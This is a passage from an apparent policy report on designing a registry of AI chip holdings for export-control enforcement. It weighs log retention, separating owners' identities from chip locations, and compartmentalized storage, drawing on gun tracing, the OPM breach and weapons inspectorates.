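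| Age of the data at the request | Fixed telephone | Mobile telephone | Internet | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 3 months | 61% | 70% | 56% | 67% |
| 3 to 6 months | 28% | 18% | 19% | 19% |
| 6 to 12 months | 8% | 11% | 18% | 12% |
| Over 1 year | 3% | 1% | 7% | 2% |

By these figures, a six-month log would have met 86 percent of requests. But six of the nine countries required companies to keep the data for a year or less, so authorities there could rarely have obtained anything older. As with the gun records, deletion limited how long a delay anyone could observe.

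The countries also told the Commission that older data was rarely needed but could be crucial. They mentioned organized crime, complex financial crimes that often surface only after several months, and slow requests from abroad. A chip smuggling case can easily involve all of these, so investigators would probably need older records than those sought in the average request for telephone data.

The EU's Court of Justice struck down the Data Retention Directive in April 2014, partly because it set the same minimum retention period for every kind of data, regardless of usefulness. Ireland and Italy had already distinguished between kinds of data, requiring two years for telephone data and one year for internet data. A chip registry could keep names, dates and serial numbers for several years and delete past site locations after a few months, since prosecutors seldom need a location more exact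 than the country.

### Limitation periods and company records

Once the limitation period for a violation ends, prosecutors can no longer bring charges for it, so the log loses most of its value as evidence. The period for American export violations is five years. A bill from Representatives Ryan Mackenzie and Joaquin Castro would extend it to ten for both civil and criminal cases. *Mackenzie, Castro Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Strengthen Export Control Enforcement* (2026), from Mackenzie's office, justifies the change by citing the complex networks, shell companies and long-running schemes that investigators now face. A House committee approved the bill 44 to 0 on April 22, according to The Lobby's *H.R. 8202* (2026). In June Mackenzie filed the same clause as an amendment to the House defense bill, and in August Senators Husted and Warner put forward a Senate version (U.S. Senate, *ECRA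 Statute of Limitations Extension*, 2026).

Under all these texts, the ten years would run from the "latest date of the violation". For a scheme that lasted from October 2022 to July 2025, like the one alleged in California, prosecutors could bring charges until July 2035, almost 13 years after the first shipment. Even a registry that kept each record for ten years would have deleted the records of the early transfers by then.

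Exporters must keep their own records for similar periods. The Census Bureau's *Record Retention* (2013) tells everyone involved in an export, including the carrier, to keep the documents for five years, and notes that the Commerce and State Departments use the same period. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Period of retention* counts the five years from the latest of several events, including the export, any known diversion and the end of the transaction, so a later known diversion restarts the period. A registry could similarly count from a chip's latest known transfer, which would keep the records of all its transfers together.

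Congress extended the limitation period for sanctions violations from five to ten years in April 2024. To match, the Treasury's sanctions office (OFAC) required companies to keep their records for ten years in its *Reporting, Procedures and Penalties Regulations* (2025). One commenter objected that EU money-laundering rules require banks to delete some of the same records after five years. OFAC kept the rule and said that its enforcement guidelines already allow for such conflicts of law. The export amendment changes only the time for bringing a case. Unless the Commerce Department also lengthened its record-keeping period, prosecutors would have ten years to bring charges while companies could destroy their records after five.

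Since companies keep these files, officials could delete the registry's log early and request the history from the companies when needed, much as American police trace guns through dealers' files. This should work with a chip maker or a large server company, but it will often fail with a small foreign reseller, which may have closed or forged its papers. The Florida defendants, for example, allegedly falsified documents and created fake contracts. If the registry keeps the entry filed at the time of the sale, officials can compare it with such papers.

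A ten-year log would be more useful to officials for punishing smugglers than for recovering useful chips. At the 1.4-fold yearly improvement that Pilz and colleagues found, a ten-year-old chip has about 3.5 percent of a new chip's performance.

Whatever the retention period, officials must be able to stop the deletion of entries they need for an open case. The Bureau's rule similarly bars companies from destroying a record once any government agency has asked for it. A hold may have to last for years, for example if a defendant flees. One of the three defendants in the Super Micro indictment, which prosecutors announced in March 2026, is a fugitive, according to The Washington Times (2026).

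A hold can reveal who is under investigation. If the log normally goes back two years, a thief who finds a four-year-old line can tell why it was kept. Officials can avoid this by copying the lines into the case file and letting the originals expire on schedule.

### Intruders who stay and backups that remain

Deletion protects less against an intruder who stays in the system. If officials keep *W* months of log and an intruder copies it every month for *D* months, the intruder gets *W* + *D* months of history. A year-long intrusion gives 18 months of history from a six-month log and 72 from a five-year log. The shorter log protects 54 months of history from before the break-in, but not the transfers made during the intrusion. Even if the register has no log, the intruder can compare each month's copy with the next to see which holders have changed, and so build a history that officials never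 kept or had already deleted.

Forgotten backups cause a similar problem, and a thief needs no skill to exploit them. If officials delete log lines after six months but keep each monthly backup for a year, the oldest backup will hold lines up to 18 months old. The FBI had a 90-day limit and purged its live records at day 80 so that its ten days of backups would also be gone by day 90. A registry with a six-month limit and 30 days of backups would have to delete its live log lines after five months.

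Officials can also encrypt each quarter's records with a separate key and destroy the key when the retention period ends, which makes the backups unreadable as well. This fails if someone has copied the key, or if an analyst has saved the records in a spreadsheet or sent them to another agency.

A registry could move old logs to offline storage, where an intruder on the network can't reach them. This works well for prosecutions, because an investigator working on a two-year-old sale can wait a day for the file. It also removes much of the reason to delete logs after six months or a year. It doesn't protect against an intruder who copied the entries before they were moved, or an employee who has access to the archive.

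Offline storage would also make routine searches rarer, because if officials have to fetch an archive for every search, they will search only for people they already suspect. In the gun study, about half of the threatened cases began with an examiner's routine search for the buyer's name in earlier records. Judging by the four prosecutions, chip officials would want one to three years of the log online for such searches. Older entries could stay in the archive until the limitation period ends.

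## Keeping owners' identities apart from chip locations

Coarser locations, thresholds and short logs all shrink the registry, but a thief who stole the remaining data could still learn which company has which chips. Separation means keeping owners' identities and chip locations in different files, joined only by a protected key. Officials lose no data, but they must ask another office to see a name and a place together.

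### Two files and a key

The owner file has one entry for each holder or end-user, with an owner number, legal name, parent company and emergency contact. The chip file has one entry for each site, with a site number, the region or address, the chip models and serial numbers, and the country that the export authorization approves. The linking key lists which owner number goes with which site number. A separate authority, such as a court office or an inspector general, keeps the key on its own computers.

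The authority can also replace the list with a secret number. For each site, it hashes the secret together with the owner number and the site number, and puts the resulting code in the chip file. To find the owner later, it repeats the calculation for every owner number until the code matches, which takes a computer well under a second even with thousands of owners. If the hash didn't include the secret, a thief with both files could run the same search.

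The two files must not share any other field that would let a thief match their records without the key, such as serial numbers or the date and size of each delivery. An export authorization usually names the buyer, the quantity and the destination, so the owner file can't include a copy of it. Chip makers' sales records also list serial numbers with buyers' names, so a thief who has those records and the chip file doesn't need the key either.

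Most routine work needs only one file. Take the 512 chips shipped to a company in Malaysia. If a location check places one of them in another country, the registry's software compares that country with the approved one in the chip file and raises an alarm, without using any names. The random sampling of serial numbers and the subtraction that reveals undeclared clusters also need only the chip file. An official looking up a company's parent opens only the owner file.

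Identifying a site's owner during an investigation requires the key. If an inspector finds 40 of the 512 chips missing, officials send the site number and a case number to the authority that holds the key. The authority checks that the case is open, logs the request and returns an owner number, which officials look up in the owner file. To find out where else the company keeps chips, they then send the owner number back and receive, say, seven site numbers. That answer reveals much more than the first, so the authority might reasonably demand a supervisor's signature before giving it.

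| What the thief has | What the thief learns |
|---|---|
| Owner file | Which companies hold chips, who controls them and whom to contact, but not how many chips they have or where |
| Chip file | The place, size and serial numbers of every site, but not who holds the chips |
| Linking key | Which meaningless numbers go together |
| Owner file and key | How many sites each named company has |
| Chip file and key | Which sites have the same unnamed owner |
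| All three | Everything |

Even alone, the owner file would give a smuggler a list of companies to approach or imitate.

Huizenga's June text for the Chip Security Act would allow a single record joining owners' identities to chip locations, although the Secretary of Commerce could still divide it into two files. Another clause may encourage that division by requiring the Secretary's proposed rules to explain how they apply in countries with privacy laws or data localization laws, which require companies to keep certain data inside the country. A host government could keep the owner file for its own companies while the U.S. government kept the serial numbers and approved countries. But American officials would then depend on that government for every owner's name in that file, even when its own officials were protecting a smuggler.

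### Pseudonymization and the separation principle

EU law calls this kind of arrangement pseudonymization when it involves people. The General Data Protection Regulation defines it as processing personal data so that nobody can attribute them to a specific person "without the use of additional information". The organization must keep that information separate and protect it. Someone who has it can reverse the process, so pseudonymized data aren't anonymous.

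How well this separation protects owners depends on who obtains the data. In September 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on comments that a banking authority had sent to a consulting firm with code numbers in place of names. It held that such data can be personal for the sender but not for a recipient with no reasonable means of identifying the people. Similarly, a foreign intelligence service with satellite images and shipping records could identify many owners in a stolen chip file whom an ordinary criminal could not.

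Medical researchers use a stricter version called the separation principle, under which nobody who works with the data sees both the identifying details and the medical content. Kelman, Bass and Holman (2002) describe Western Australia's version in *Research Use of Linked Health Data*. Hospitals and other data holders send a linkage unit their patients' names, birth dates and addresses, but not their diagnoses. The unit works out which records belong to the same person and assigns that person a code. The data holders then send researchers the medical details with the code in place of the name. Researchers can follow a patient from a hospital stay to a death record without learning who the patient was. Each project gets its own codes, so two research teams can't combine their files.

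A chip registry can't copy this completely. Medical researchers rarely need a name, so a linkage unit can refuse almost every request for one. Enforcement officials need a name in every serious case, so there must be a routine way to use the key to trace a site to its owner, which an intruder can try to use too. Someone who took over an investigator's account could send false requests until the authority noticed. A cap on answers would slow this down. At 20 a day, an intruder would need 50 working days to identify the owners of all 1,000 sites in the invented registry.

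### What officials lose

| Task | What the chip file can do alone | When officials need the key |
|---|---|---|
| Spotting diversion abroad | Show that a chip has left its approved country | When a chip changes hands inside one country |
| Finding undeclared clusters | Supply the declared total | To learn whether neighboring small sites have the same owner |
| Sending an inspector to a site | Supply the place and the expected serial numbers | To name the holder in the demand for entry |
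| Reconstructing past ownership | Supply serial numbers and transfer dates | For every buyer and seller in the chain |
| Acting quickly against particular machines | Identify the site | To reach whoever controls the machines, at any hour |

The delay is the easiest drawback to reduce. If the authority with the key works only on weekdays, a request made on Friday evening waits until Monday, which gives smugglers the weekend to move the chips. An office that answers around the clock would remove most of the delay. The authority could also answer urgent requests immediately and review them the next day, but an intruder would then mark every request as urgent.

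The lost ability to browse is harder to make up for. For example, 40 new companies registered at one address might each hold 90 chips in the same three data centers. An analyst with only the owner file would see 40 companies at one address, which is common because company-formation agents register thousands of firms at their own offices. An analyst with only the chip file would see three buildings with many small holdings, which is normal for buildings that rent out space. Only someone with the joined record would see that the same 40 companies fill the same three buildings. Officials can ask for the key once they suspect something, but in this case they would need the joined record to become suspicious. The FBI's gun purchase checks show how much routine searches can matter, since searches by buyer's name led to about half of the cases that the one-day deletion rule threatened.

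The most serious loss is the ability to add up one owner's holdings. Someone who owns 100 small sites can escape a per-site threshold, and under this separation they also escape a limit on an owner's total, because the chip file contains 100 small entries with nothing to connect them.

The authority with the key can total the chips for each owner number itself. Every quarter, the office that runs the chip file sends it the site numbers and chip counts, and the authority returns only the numbers of owners above the limit. Officials then look up those owners' names, without anyone seeing a company's name next to its locations. This is probably the best way to check a fixed rule such as a yearly cap. It doesn't replace browsing, because someone has to think of the question in advance.

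Officials should be careful where they record the result. If the owner file lists a company's total as 5,217 chips and the chip file contains one site with 5,217, a thief with both files can probably match the company to the site. An entry that records only "above the limit" reveals much less.

### Owners that anyone can recognize

Separating owners' identities from chip locations hides little about the largest sites. Outsiders can find a site with 100,000 chips and usually know who owns it, so they can match an unnamed entry of that size in one region to its owner almost immediately. There are also very few candidates, since Epoch AI estimates that five companies own most of the world's AI computing power.

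Suppose five large firms own the invented registry's 20 giant sites and 60 of its 180 medium ones. Another 40 firms own three medium sites each, and 400 small companies own two small sites each. A thief who steals both files but not the key can still name the owner of every giant site from public sources. Guessing at random gets, on average, four of the medium sites right among 45 owners and two of the small sites right among 400. The thief then has the right owner for about 26 of the 1,000 sites, but those 26 have 68 percent of the computing power.

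This is less damaging than it looks, because the thief already knew who owned the giant sites. Separation could still hide the tenants there, though a thief might guess them, since few companies can use 100,000 chips at once. Separation is most useful for the other 980 sites, where outsiders have little other information.

### One stable number per owner

If every site in the chip file shows its owner's permanent number, officials can do most of the analysis they could do with names. They can add up holdings and look for patterns, and can see, for example, that owner 417 has gone from two sites to nine in a year. They ask for the key only when they want to know who owner 417 is.

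It also makes owners easier to recognize, because a thief who learns who owns one site also learns who owns every other site with the same number. In the invented registry, a thief who recognizes the five large firms by their giant sites also learns which 60 medium sites are theirs. For the remaining owners, the thief can only match numbers to names at random, and on average would get one medium-sized firm and one small company right.

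| Design | Sites whose owner a thief can name | H100-equivalents at those sites |
|---|---|---|
| Joined record | 1,000 | 2,980,000 (100%) |
| Separate files, new code for each site | 26 on average | 2,020,200 (68%) |
| Separate files, one stable number per owner | 85 on average | 2,315,200 (78%) |

The extra 59 sites matter more than their number suggests because most are sites that a large firm may not have announced. A rival would therefore learn something new from the theft.

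Changing owner numbers every year doesn't help much. Medical researchers can give each project new codes because the new file has nothing else in common with the old one, but chips keep the same serial numbers from year to year. A thief with two yearly copies of the file could use the serial numbers to match each old owner number to the new one. Officials could instead give each owner a different number in each region. They could then add up an owner's holdings within a region, but would need the authority with the key to find the owner's national total.

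A thief can identify an owner from the pattern of its sites, even without a giant site to start from. The best-known evidence for this comes from mobile phones. In *Unique in the Crowd*, Yves-Alexandre de Montjoye and colleagues (2013) studied 15 months of phone records for 1.5 million people. The records had no names and showed only the nearest antenna and the hour of each call or message. Four such points, picked at random, were enough to single out 95 percent of the people, and two points singled out more than half. Uniqueness fell very slowly as the data got coarser, roughly as the tenth root of the resolution, so data ten times coarser would still leave about four-fifths of it.

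The study measured how many traces were unique but did not try to identify the people behind them. To do that, an outsider would need to know from another source where a person had been at four moments. Companies are easier to identify because they announce new data centers and there are at most thousands of candidates, rather than 1.5 million.

By a rough calculation, a thief would need only a few announcements to identify a company in the chip file. Suppose 100 owners each have sites in five of the 20 regions, chosen at random, and the file gives each owner a stable number. A thief who knows two of a company's regions will almost always find other owners who are also in both. With three known regions, the company is the only match about 42 percent of the time, and with four, about 90 percent. Real companies cluster where power is cheap, which makes their patterns more alike, but the size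 of each site and the date it opened would make them easier to tell apart.

The comparison with phones fails for the smallest owners. People move all day and leave hundreds of location points, but a company with a single site leaves the same point every quarter, so a stable owner number reveals nothing extra about it. The number reveals the most about firms with about four to a few dozen sites, which are large enough to have a pattern but often too small for anyone to have mapped them.

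### How American gun tracing works

The United States has kept gun buyers' names apart from a central file of guns since 1968. Licensed dealers keep the forms that name their buyers, and police who recover a gun at a crime scene have only its markings. The Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF) matches the markings to the forms one gun at a time.

ATF may not build a searchable list of gun owners. Its proposed rule *Firearm Records Retention Periods* (2026) recounts that every annual budget from 1979 to 2011 barred the agency from centralizing dealers' records, and that Congress then made the restriction permanent. A 1986 law also prohibits a registry of guns, gun owners or gun sales.

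In the workflow described in ATF (2023), a gun trace starts with the maker or importer, whose records lead to a wholesaler, whose records lead to a shop that has the buyer's form. An average successful trace involves 3.5 licensed businesses, according to ATF's replies to industry comments (ATF, 2025). Each business must by law answer within 24 hours. The average trace takes 9.3 days, against goals of 24 hours for urgent requests and seven days for routine ones. A trade association asked for five business days to answer routine requests, but ATF replied that the delays would add up along the chain and could make a trace take up to five times as long.

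ATF received 654,879 trace requests in the 2025 fiscal year, according to its *Facts and Figures for Fiscal Year 2025*, and its rule proposal lists 477,401 successful traces for that year, or about 73 percent. For 2024, the proposal lists 614,995 traces and 464,325 successes, or 76 percent. A successful trace means that ATF identified a buyer, and solving a crime takes several more steps.

Urgent traces can be much faster than the average. ATF (2026), a fact sheet defending the tracing center, describes the 2022 parade shooting in Highland Park, Illinois, where a trace of the abandoned rifle led police to a man they hadn't suspected, and they arrested him within hours. After a 2023 mass shooting in Los Angeles County, a recovered gun produced no result in California's own system, but an urgent ATF trace identified the suspect. Although the agency chose to publicize these cases, they show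 that staff can trace a serial number to a name within hours, even without a central list, if they work around the clock.

The system is also less decentralized than it appears. Dealers who go out of business must send their records to ATF. According to ATF, 46 percent of trace requests in 2022 and 2023 relied on those records. By June 2025 the agency had about 1.3 billion images of them. Staff can't search the images by a person's name or the text on them.

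Supporters and critics disagree about whether this archive amounts to a gun registry. The Office of Rep. Michael Cloud's *Congressman Michael Cloud Demands Response from ATF on Illegal National Gun Registry* argues that a collection of this size would violate the federal ban. NRA-ILA's *ATF Director Corrects Gun Control Advocates on Regulatory Reform* (2026), from the National Rifle Association's lobbying arm, calls even the dealers' own files a "semi-decentralized registry" of lawful buyers. In *ATF Proposal Would Make Older Crime Guns Untraceable*, published by the gun control group Everytown, Parsons (2026) instead points to four federal provisions against a registry and to the ATF director's assurance that nobody can search the records by name. A House subcommittee held a hearing on the dispute on November 18, 2026, according to Targeted News Service.

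They also disagree about how useful the traces are. NRA-ILA objects that a trace finds only the first retail buyer, and cites a 2019 Justice Department survey in which about 10 percent of prisoners who had a gun during their offense had got it from a retail source. Everytown replies in its *Comment on Proposed Rule on “Firearm Records Retention Periods”* (2026) that the first sale gives investigators a lead even if the gun has changed hands since. In 2024, 49,920 successful traces used records more than 20 years old. ATF, which has proposed destroying records after 20 or 30 years, sees these traces as a declining share, about 11 percent, while Everytown sees them as tens of thousands of investigations a year.

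### What a chip registry can take from gun tracing

Most of the 9.3 days goes to asking several businesses in turn, each with its own files. A chip registry with one owner file and one authority for the key would need a single request, so gun tracing overstates the delay that separation itself would cause. But it probably understates the difficulty of leaving buyers' names with foreign resellers. ATF can compel an answer within a day and revoke a dealer's license, yet its 8,472 compliance inspections in 2025 found 40,763 violations of the rule that dealers keep accurate, timely records of the guns they receive and sell. More than half of those inspections found no violations of any kind, so the errors are concentrated in a minority of businesses.

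Chip makers and large server companies could use a system like NTC Connect, described in ATF's *National Tracing Center Fact Sheet* (2025). Participating gun companies keep their own electronic sales records and let the agency search them by serial number only. A similar system for chips would let officials quickly find a chip's buyer without letting them look up all the chips a buyer has.

Export officials need that second path to add up an owner's holdings, but gun tracing gives no evidence on how to provide it safely, because American law forbids it. As a narrow exception, a dealer must report to ATF anyone who buys two or more handguns from it within five consecutive business days. A chip registry could similarly require sellers to report any buyer who takes more than a set number of chips in a quarter, and keep the other names separate from chip locations. Buyers could avoid the report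 by using several sellers, as gun buyers can by going to several shops.

Investigators can sometimes rebuild the pattern anyway. In a 2023 case in Atlanta, a dealer reported young men paying cash for rifles in bulk. ATF traced about 116 guns, which led it to other dealers, more buyers, and a group smuggling weapons to Mexico. The traces worked because a dealer had noticed the pattern first. A chip reseller who profits from the sales has less reason to report them.

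ATF has not always complied with the legal ban on centralizing records. In a 2016 audit, the Government Accountability Office found that ATF's archive of imaged records from closed dealers was lawful, but that the agency had breached the spending restriction by keeping electronic sales records from some closed companies together on one of its servers. ATF deleted those records that year. Officials running a chip registry would face the same temptation whenever a reseller closed. The safest approach would be to remove the serial numbers from the reseller's files, send them to the other office, and give the remaining records to the office that runs the owner file. If both sets of records passed through one shared system, a thief inside that system could copy the link between owners and serial numbers before anyone separated them.

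## Splitting storage so that one intrusion does not open everything

Even if owners' names are in another file, a thief who opens the chip file can copy the chip records for all 1,000 sites in the invented registry. Compartments limit this loss. A compartment is a part of the stored data that needs its own access rights, so entry to one part doesn't open the others. One authority still holds all the data, but behind separate access rights, keys or networks.

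Officials can divide the records into compartments by region, case or age. A regional compartment might hold the records for every site in Malaysia, a case compartment those about one suspected smuggler, and an age compartment all entries more than a year old.

Separation splits up the fields of each record, while each compartment holds complete records for only part of the registry. Designers can use both by giving each region an owner file and a chip file, joined by a linking key. An authority can instead leave records with independent holders, such as chip makers or foreign governments, but these holders can refuse a request or go out of business. If the authority keeps all the records in its own compartments, it doesn't depend on anyone else's cooperation, but its director could order the staff to merge the compartments.

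### Twenty regional compartments

Suppose each of the invented registry's 20 regions is a compartment with 50 sites. A thief who breaks into one compartment gets 5 percent of the sites. An investigator tracing an owner active in eight regions needs eight approvals. If each approval takes half a working day and the investigator learns of the next region only from the previous answer, the trace takes four working days. Requesting all eight approvals at once would take half a day, but the investigator would have to know the eight regions in advance.

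Larger compartments need fewer approvals but expose more. The table also shows how much an intruder would get by moving from one compartment to the next, if officials had a one in five chance of stopping each move. With 20 compartments, the intruder would copy about 4.9 on average (1 + 0.8 + 0.8² + … + 0.8¹⁹).

| Compartments | Sites exposed by entry to one | Average share copied by an intruder who keeps going | Approvals to trace an owner in eight random regions |
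|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 (100%) | 100% | 1 |
| 5 | 200 (20%) | 67% | 4.5 on average |
| 10 | 100 (10%) | 45% | 6.5 on average |
| 20 | 50 (5%) | 25% | 8 |

The benefit depends on the intruder having to take a new risk to enter each further compartment. If each of the 20 regional databases instead had its own independent 4 percent chance of theft per year, the registry would lose 4 percent of its data in an average year, the same as a single file with that chance of theft. A total loss would be almost impossible, but a thief would copy at least one region's data in 56 percent of years. Twenty badly maintained databases could therefore lose more data on average than one well-maintained database.

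### The parts and their limits

With **segmented databases**, each region has its own database, and network rules block traffic between them. An intruder who exploits a flaw in one region's reporting form can't read another region's records from there. But if all 20 regions use the same software, they all have the same flaw.

Need-to-know access limits each official to certain records, such as those for the regions and open cases they work on. This makes a stolen account much less useful to an intruder, but it doesn't protect the records that the account's owner is allowed to see.

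Under two-person approval, one official requests a record and another must agree to release it, so a bribed employee can't take records alone. If each account has a 1 percent chance of being stolen in a year, and the risks are independent, the chance that a thief gets both is 0.01 percent. The risks aren't independent if both accounts use the same login system. Approval is also useless if the second official agrees to everything, which is likely when there are dozens of requests a day.

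Limits on query volume slow bulk copying through ordinary accounts. If an analyst can open at most five site records a day, copying one region takes ten working days. An intruder who copies the database file or a backup bypasses the limit.

Logs of who opened which records don't prevent theft by themselves, but officials can use them to discover a theft and measure it. MeriTalk reports that managers of the Defense Department's clearance database planned to email warnings to users who had looked up their own records. The FBI agent Robert Hanssen, who spied for Moscow for 22 years, had used his authorized access to an FBI database to search for himself. A chip registry could include decoy entries for invented companies, which no official has any reason to look up, and raise an alarm whenever someone opened one. The logs should go to a separate machine with different administrators, or an intruder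 with administrator rights could erase them.

An archive with no network connection keeps old logs away from remote intruders without deleting them. Staff have to carry files to it on a drive or send them over a one-way link. If only the latest quarter stays online, a break-in to one regional compartment rates 200 on the rough exposure score instead of 2,400.

### One account that opens everything

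All these barriers fail if one administrator account opens every compartment. Suppose the registry has 40 analysts, each with access to one region, and two administrators with access to all 20 regions. A thief who steals one of the 42 accounts at random would get 9.5 percent of the registry on average, and the two administrator accounts contribute half of that average. The expected loss is higher with a competent thief, who would target the administrators.

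A shared login system has the same effect, because whoever controls it can log in as anyone. So does a single backup server that copies all 20 databases every night, or one program that installs updates on all of them.

Giving each region two administrators would take 40 people, probably too many for a small agency. A compromise is to sort the regions into four groups of five and give each group two administrators and its own login system. Stealing one administrator's account would then expose 25 percent of the registry. Another office can hold the encryption keys so that the people who maintain the servers can't read the data.

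### The theft from the Office of Personnel Management

The US Office of Personnel Management (OPM) kept personnel and background investigation files for much of the federal government. In 2014 and 2015, intruders whom US officials suspected of working for China copied background files on 21.5 million people, personnel records on 4.2 million and fingerprints of 5.6 million. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber Intrusion into U.S. Office of Personnel Management* reports that the background files covered people who had applied since 2000, and many of their spouses and partners.

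Krebs on Security (2016), a news site, summarizes the timeline in a House committee's staff report. In spring 2014 OPM was watching one intruder when, on May 7, a second logged in with a contractor's credentials. OPM found keystroke-recording software on several database administrators' workstations and expelled the first intruder on May 27. The second stayed, copied the background files in July and August and the personnel records in December, and began copying the fingerprints in late March 2015. OPM found the first sign of this intruder on April 15, 2015.

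According to the hearing transcript in the House Oversight Committee's *OPM Data Breach* (2015), the Office of Personnel Management (OPM) had its background files and personnel records in two different systems, and the personnel records were in a data center run by the Interior Department. The intruders reached both. Katherine Archuleta, then OPM's director, testified that encryption would not have prevented the theft, because the intruders had stolen privileged accounts that could decrypt the data.

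OPM was also combining more of its records. Nextgov's *OPM merges security investigation databases* (May 2014) described a plan under which employees would need a completed investigation, or interim access, to open the unified database. That rule would not stop an intruder who logged in as an approved employee.

Splitting the files by region or agency would have helped only if different administrators had run each part. An offline archive would probably have helped more. The committee's chairman, Jason Chaffetz, asked why OPM kept files on the network for people it wasn't investigating, and said it should have walled them off. If applications arrived evenly over about 15 years, moving all but the latest year's files offline would have put roughly 93 percent of them out of reach. Intruders who stayed for months would still have seen new files and any old ones that staff brought back online.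 A simpler measure might have been enough. The committee's staff concluded that requiring a second proof of identity for remote logins would have ended the intruder's access.

Query limits would have stopped anyone from copying millions of files through an ordinary account, but they protect a chip registry less because it has far fewer records. The second intruder had about 245 weekdays inside OPM. With a limit of five records a day, that is long enough to copy the records of all 1,000 sites in the invented registry, unless the account can open records from only one region.

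OPM's logs were also poor. Nextgov's *Congressional Probe Says OPM Hackers Arrived in 2012* (2016) reports that House staff found traces of intruders from 2012 and concluded that the country would never know for certain everything the intruders took. In 2024, the Defense Department agency that now runs most background investigations still used some of OPM's old systems, and GAO's *Personnel Vetting* (2024) found that the agency had not fully addressed the planning steps in the department's risk framework.

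### The database that stayed apart

A 2004 law required a single database of security clearances, but officials chose to search the existing databases together instead, partly because some expected a merged one to attract more hacking, according to GAO's *Personnel Security Clearances* (2010). The intelligence agencies refused to join a merged system and kept their own database, Scattered Castles, unconnected to the others to protect covert staff. The Daily Beast reports that about three years later intelligence officials began working with OPM on uploading clearance records from OPM's system. On the public evidence, the theft did not reach Scattered Castles. Officials denied that it had affected the database, but they would neither confirm nor deny that anyone had linked it to the others.

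The CIA ran its own background checks, so its officers had no files at OPM, but the absence of those files could still expose them. Krebs on Security cites a Washington Post report that the CIA withdrew officers from the embassy in Beijing because China could have compared the State Department staff there with the stolen files and seen who was missing. A chip registry would have the same problem if it kept military sites only in a special compartment. A thief with one region's file and a public list of its large data centers could see which buildings had no entry. Officials could avoid this by giving each military site an ordinary-looking entry in the regional file and keeping only the sensitive fields in the special compartment.

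Intruders can also change records. Nobody has found evidence that the OPM intruders did so, although some specialists thought they could have. In a chip registry, someone with edit access could mark 500 diverted chips as present. Regional compartments would confine such changes to one region, and requiring two people for each edit would make them harder.

### The chemical facility tool

In January 2024, intruders broke into the Chemical Security Assessment Tool, a system run by the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) through which companies reported dangerous chemicals to the government. The tool held several kinds of records together: surveys of the chemicals at each site, assessments of the site's weaknesses, its security plans, user accounts, and personal details of people whom the government had checked for terrorist ties. Senator Chuck Grassley, quoting CISA's notice,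 puts the number of people checked at 506,191.

CISA (2024) told companies in a letter that an intruder had installed a program for running commands on the remote access device in front of the tool, and had used it several times over two days. CISA noticed on January 26, three days after the intrusion began, and took the system offline. It found no sign that the intruder had got past the device or copied any data. All the data in the tool was encrypted, the keys were out of the intruder's reach, and each application had its own controls.

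This is the arrangement that compartment designers recommend, and the outcome at CISA was far better than at OPM. But the intruder at CISA had three days and the one at OPM had eleven months, so we can't tell how much of the difference came from the barriers. The public also has only CISA's account of the intrusion. Grassley wrote in a later letter that he still hadn't received the results of the forensic analysis he requested in July 2024.

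More compartments would mainly have reduced the number of people CISA had to warn. Because all the filings were behind the same entry device, CISA notified everyone who might have submitted anything between June 2007 and July 2023. With a separate entry device for the personal data, it might not have needed to warn the half million people. CISA could also have moved the old filings offline in the six months before the break-in, because the program's legal authority had lapsed in July 2023.

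CISA had never had the authority to collect those people's addresses, so it couldn't contact them directly. It asked the companies to pass on the warning or voluntarily send it the contact details. The operator of a chip registry that recorded no contact details would have the same difficulty warning people after a theft.

### How two weapons inspectorates store declarations

The chemical weapons inspectorate, the OPCW, classifies confidential information as OPCW Restricted, Protected or Highly Protected, depending on how much damage its disclosure could do and how much advantage it could give someone. Under the OPCW's confidentiality annex, each job has a written description of the confidential information the employee may see. The organization must tell a country's government at least 30 days before clearing an employee to see information about that country. Staff also store information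 in a form that doesn't directly identify the facility it concerns, as far as effective verification permits.

The annex also allows photographs and plans that inspectors need only for one facility to be kept locked there. A chip registry could do the same with floor plans and rack-by-rack lists of serial numbers. A thief at headquarters would then find none of these documents, and a thief at one site would find only that site's. Because the papers would be on the chip holder's premises, inspectors would need to seal the cabinet and keep a hash of the contents to detect any substitution.

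The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civilian nuclear material, has a similar rule. Its 1972 model safeguards agreement lets a government ask inspectors to examine especially sensitive design information on the country's own premises. The government doesn't have to send the agency a copy, as long as inspectors can return to examine the information again.

The two inspectorates differ more in what information leaves headquarters. The nuclear agency's model agreement restricts specific information about a country to the agency's governing board and to staff who need it for their work. The OPCW shares declarations with its members, and OPCW (2025) describes an electronic exchange through which they can now receive documents up to the Highly Protected level, including redacted declarations twice a year. The OPCW's internal compartments can't protect those copies. If theft were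 the main concern, an international chip registry would do better to follow the nuclear agency, although its members would then have to trust the inspectors' conclusions without seeing the data.

### The objection that compartments blind investigators

The best-known argument against compartments comes from the 9/11 Commission, which objected that need-to-know rules assume officials can tell in advance who will need a piece of information. The National Security Agency had information that would have helped identify the hijacker Nawaf al Hazmi in January 2000, but nobody asked for it. In other cases, agencies distributed information only through a compartmented channel, or couldn't share it when asked.

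Chip officials could make the same mistake if they split the registry by region. If someone buys 150 chips in each of eight regions, each regional analyst sees one small purchase and nobody sees the total of 1,200. A holder that has sold chips illegally could also declare the same serial numbers in two regions, and analysts who each saw only one region wouldn't notice the duplicate.

The argument is somewhat weaker for a registry than for intelligence work. Registry entries all have the same fields, so a computer can check them across regions without showing them to anyone, whereas the importance of an intelligence report often depends on who reads it. Each compartment could compute a code from every serial number using a shared secret and send only the codes to a central machine each night. Matching codes from different regions would reveal a duplicate. Like the quarterly totals of each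 owner's holdings, this check can't find a pattern that nobody has thought of in advance.

### A supervised search across compartments

The commission wanted agencies to keep their own databases, rather than combine them into one, but make them searchable by other agencies, with rules controlling access to each piece of data and a record of every query. It also wanted agencies to circulate reports in their most shareable form, without the sources and methods, so that an analyst could see that the information existed and ask for more.

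In a chip registry, an investigator would enter a company's name and a case number, and the search service would send the query to all 20 compartments. Each would check the investigator's rights, search its own records and return only the number of chips. The investigator would see 150 chips in each of eight regions and so have a reason to request the addresses. That request would still require an approval for each region. The service would log the query but keep no copy of the answers.

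The clearance databases are a precedent for split storage. By 2010 officials could search, from one entry point, two databases that together covered about 90 percent of federal clearance holders. An OPM official told GAO that merging them into a single database would offer no additional functions.

A search service also gives intruders a new way in. A thief with an investigator's account could look up each company on a list of names. The invented registry has 445 owners, so at 20 questions a day the thief would have every owner's regional totals in 23 working days, but no addresses or serial numbers. Officials could slow this down by rejecting any question without a valid case number and tying each case number to a few companies.

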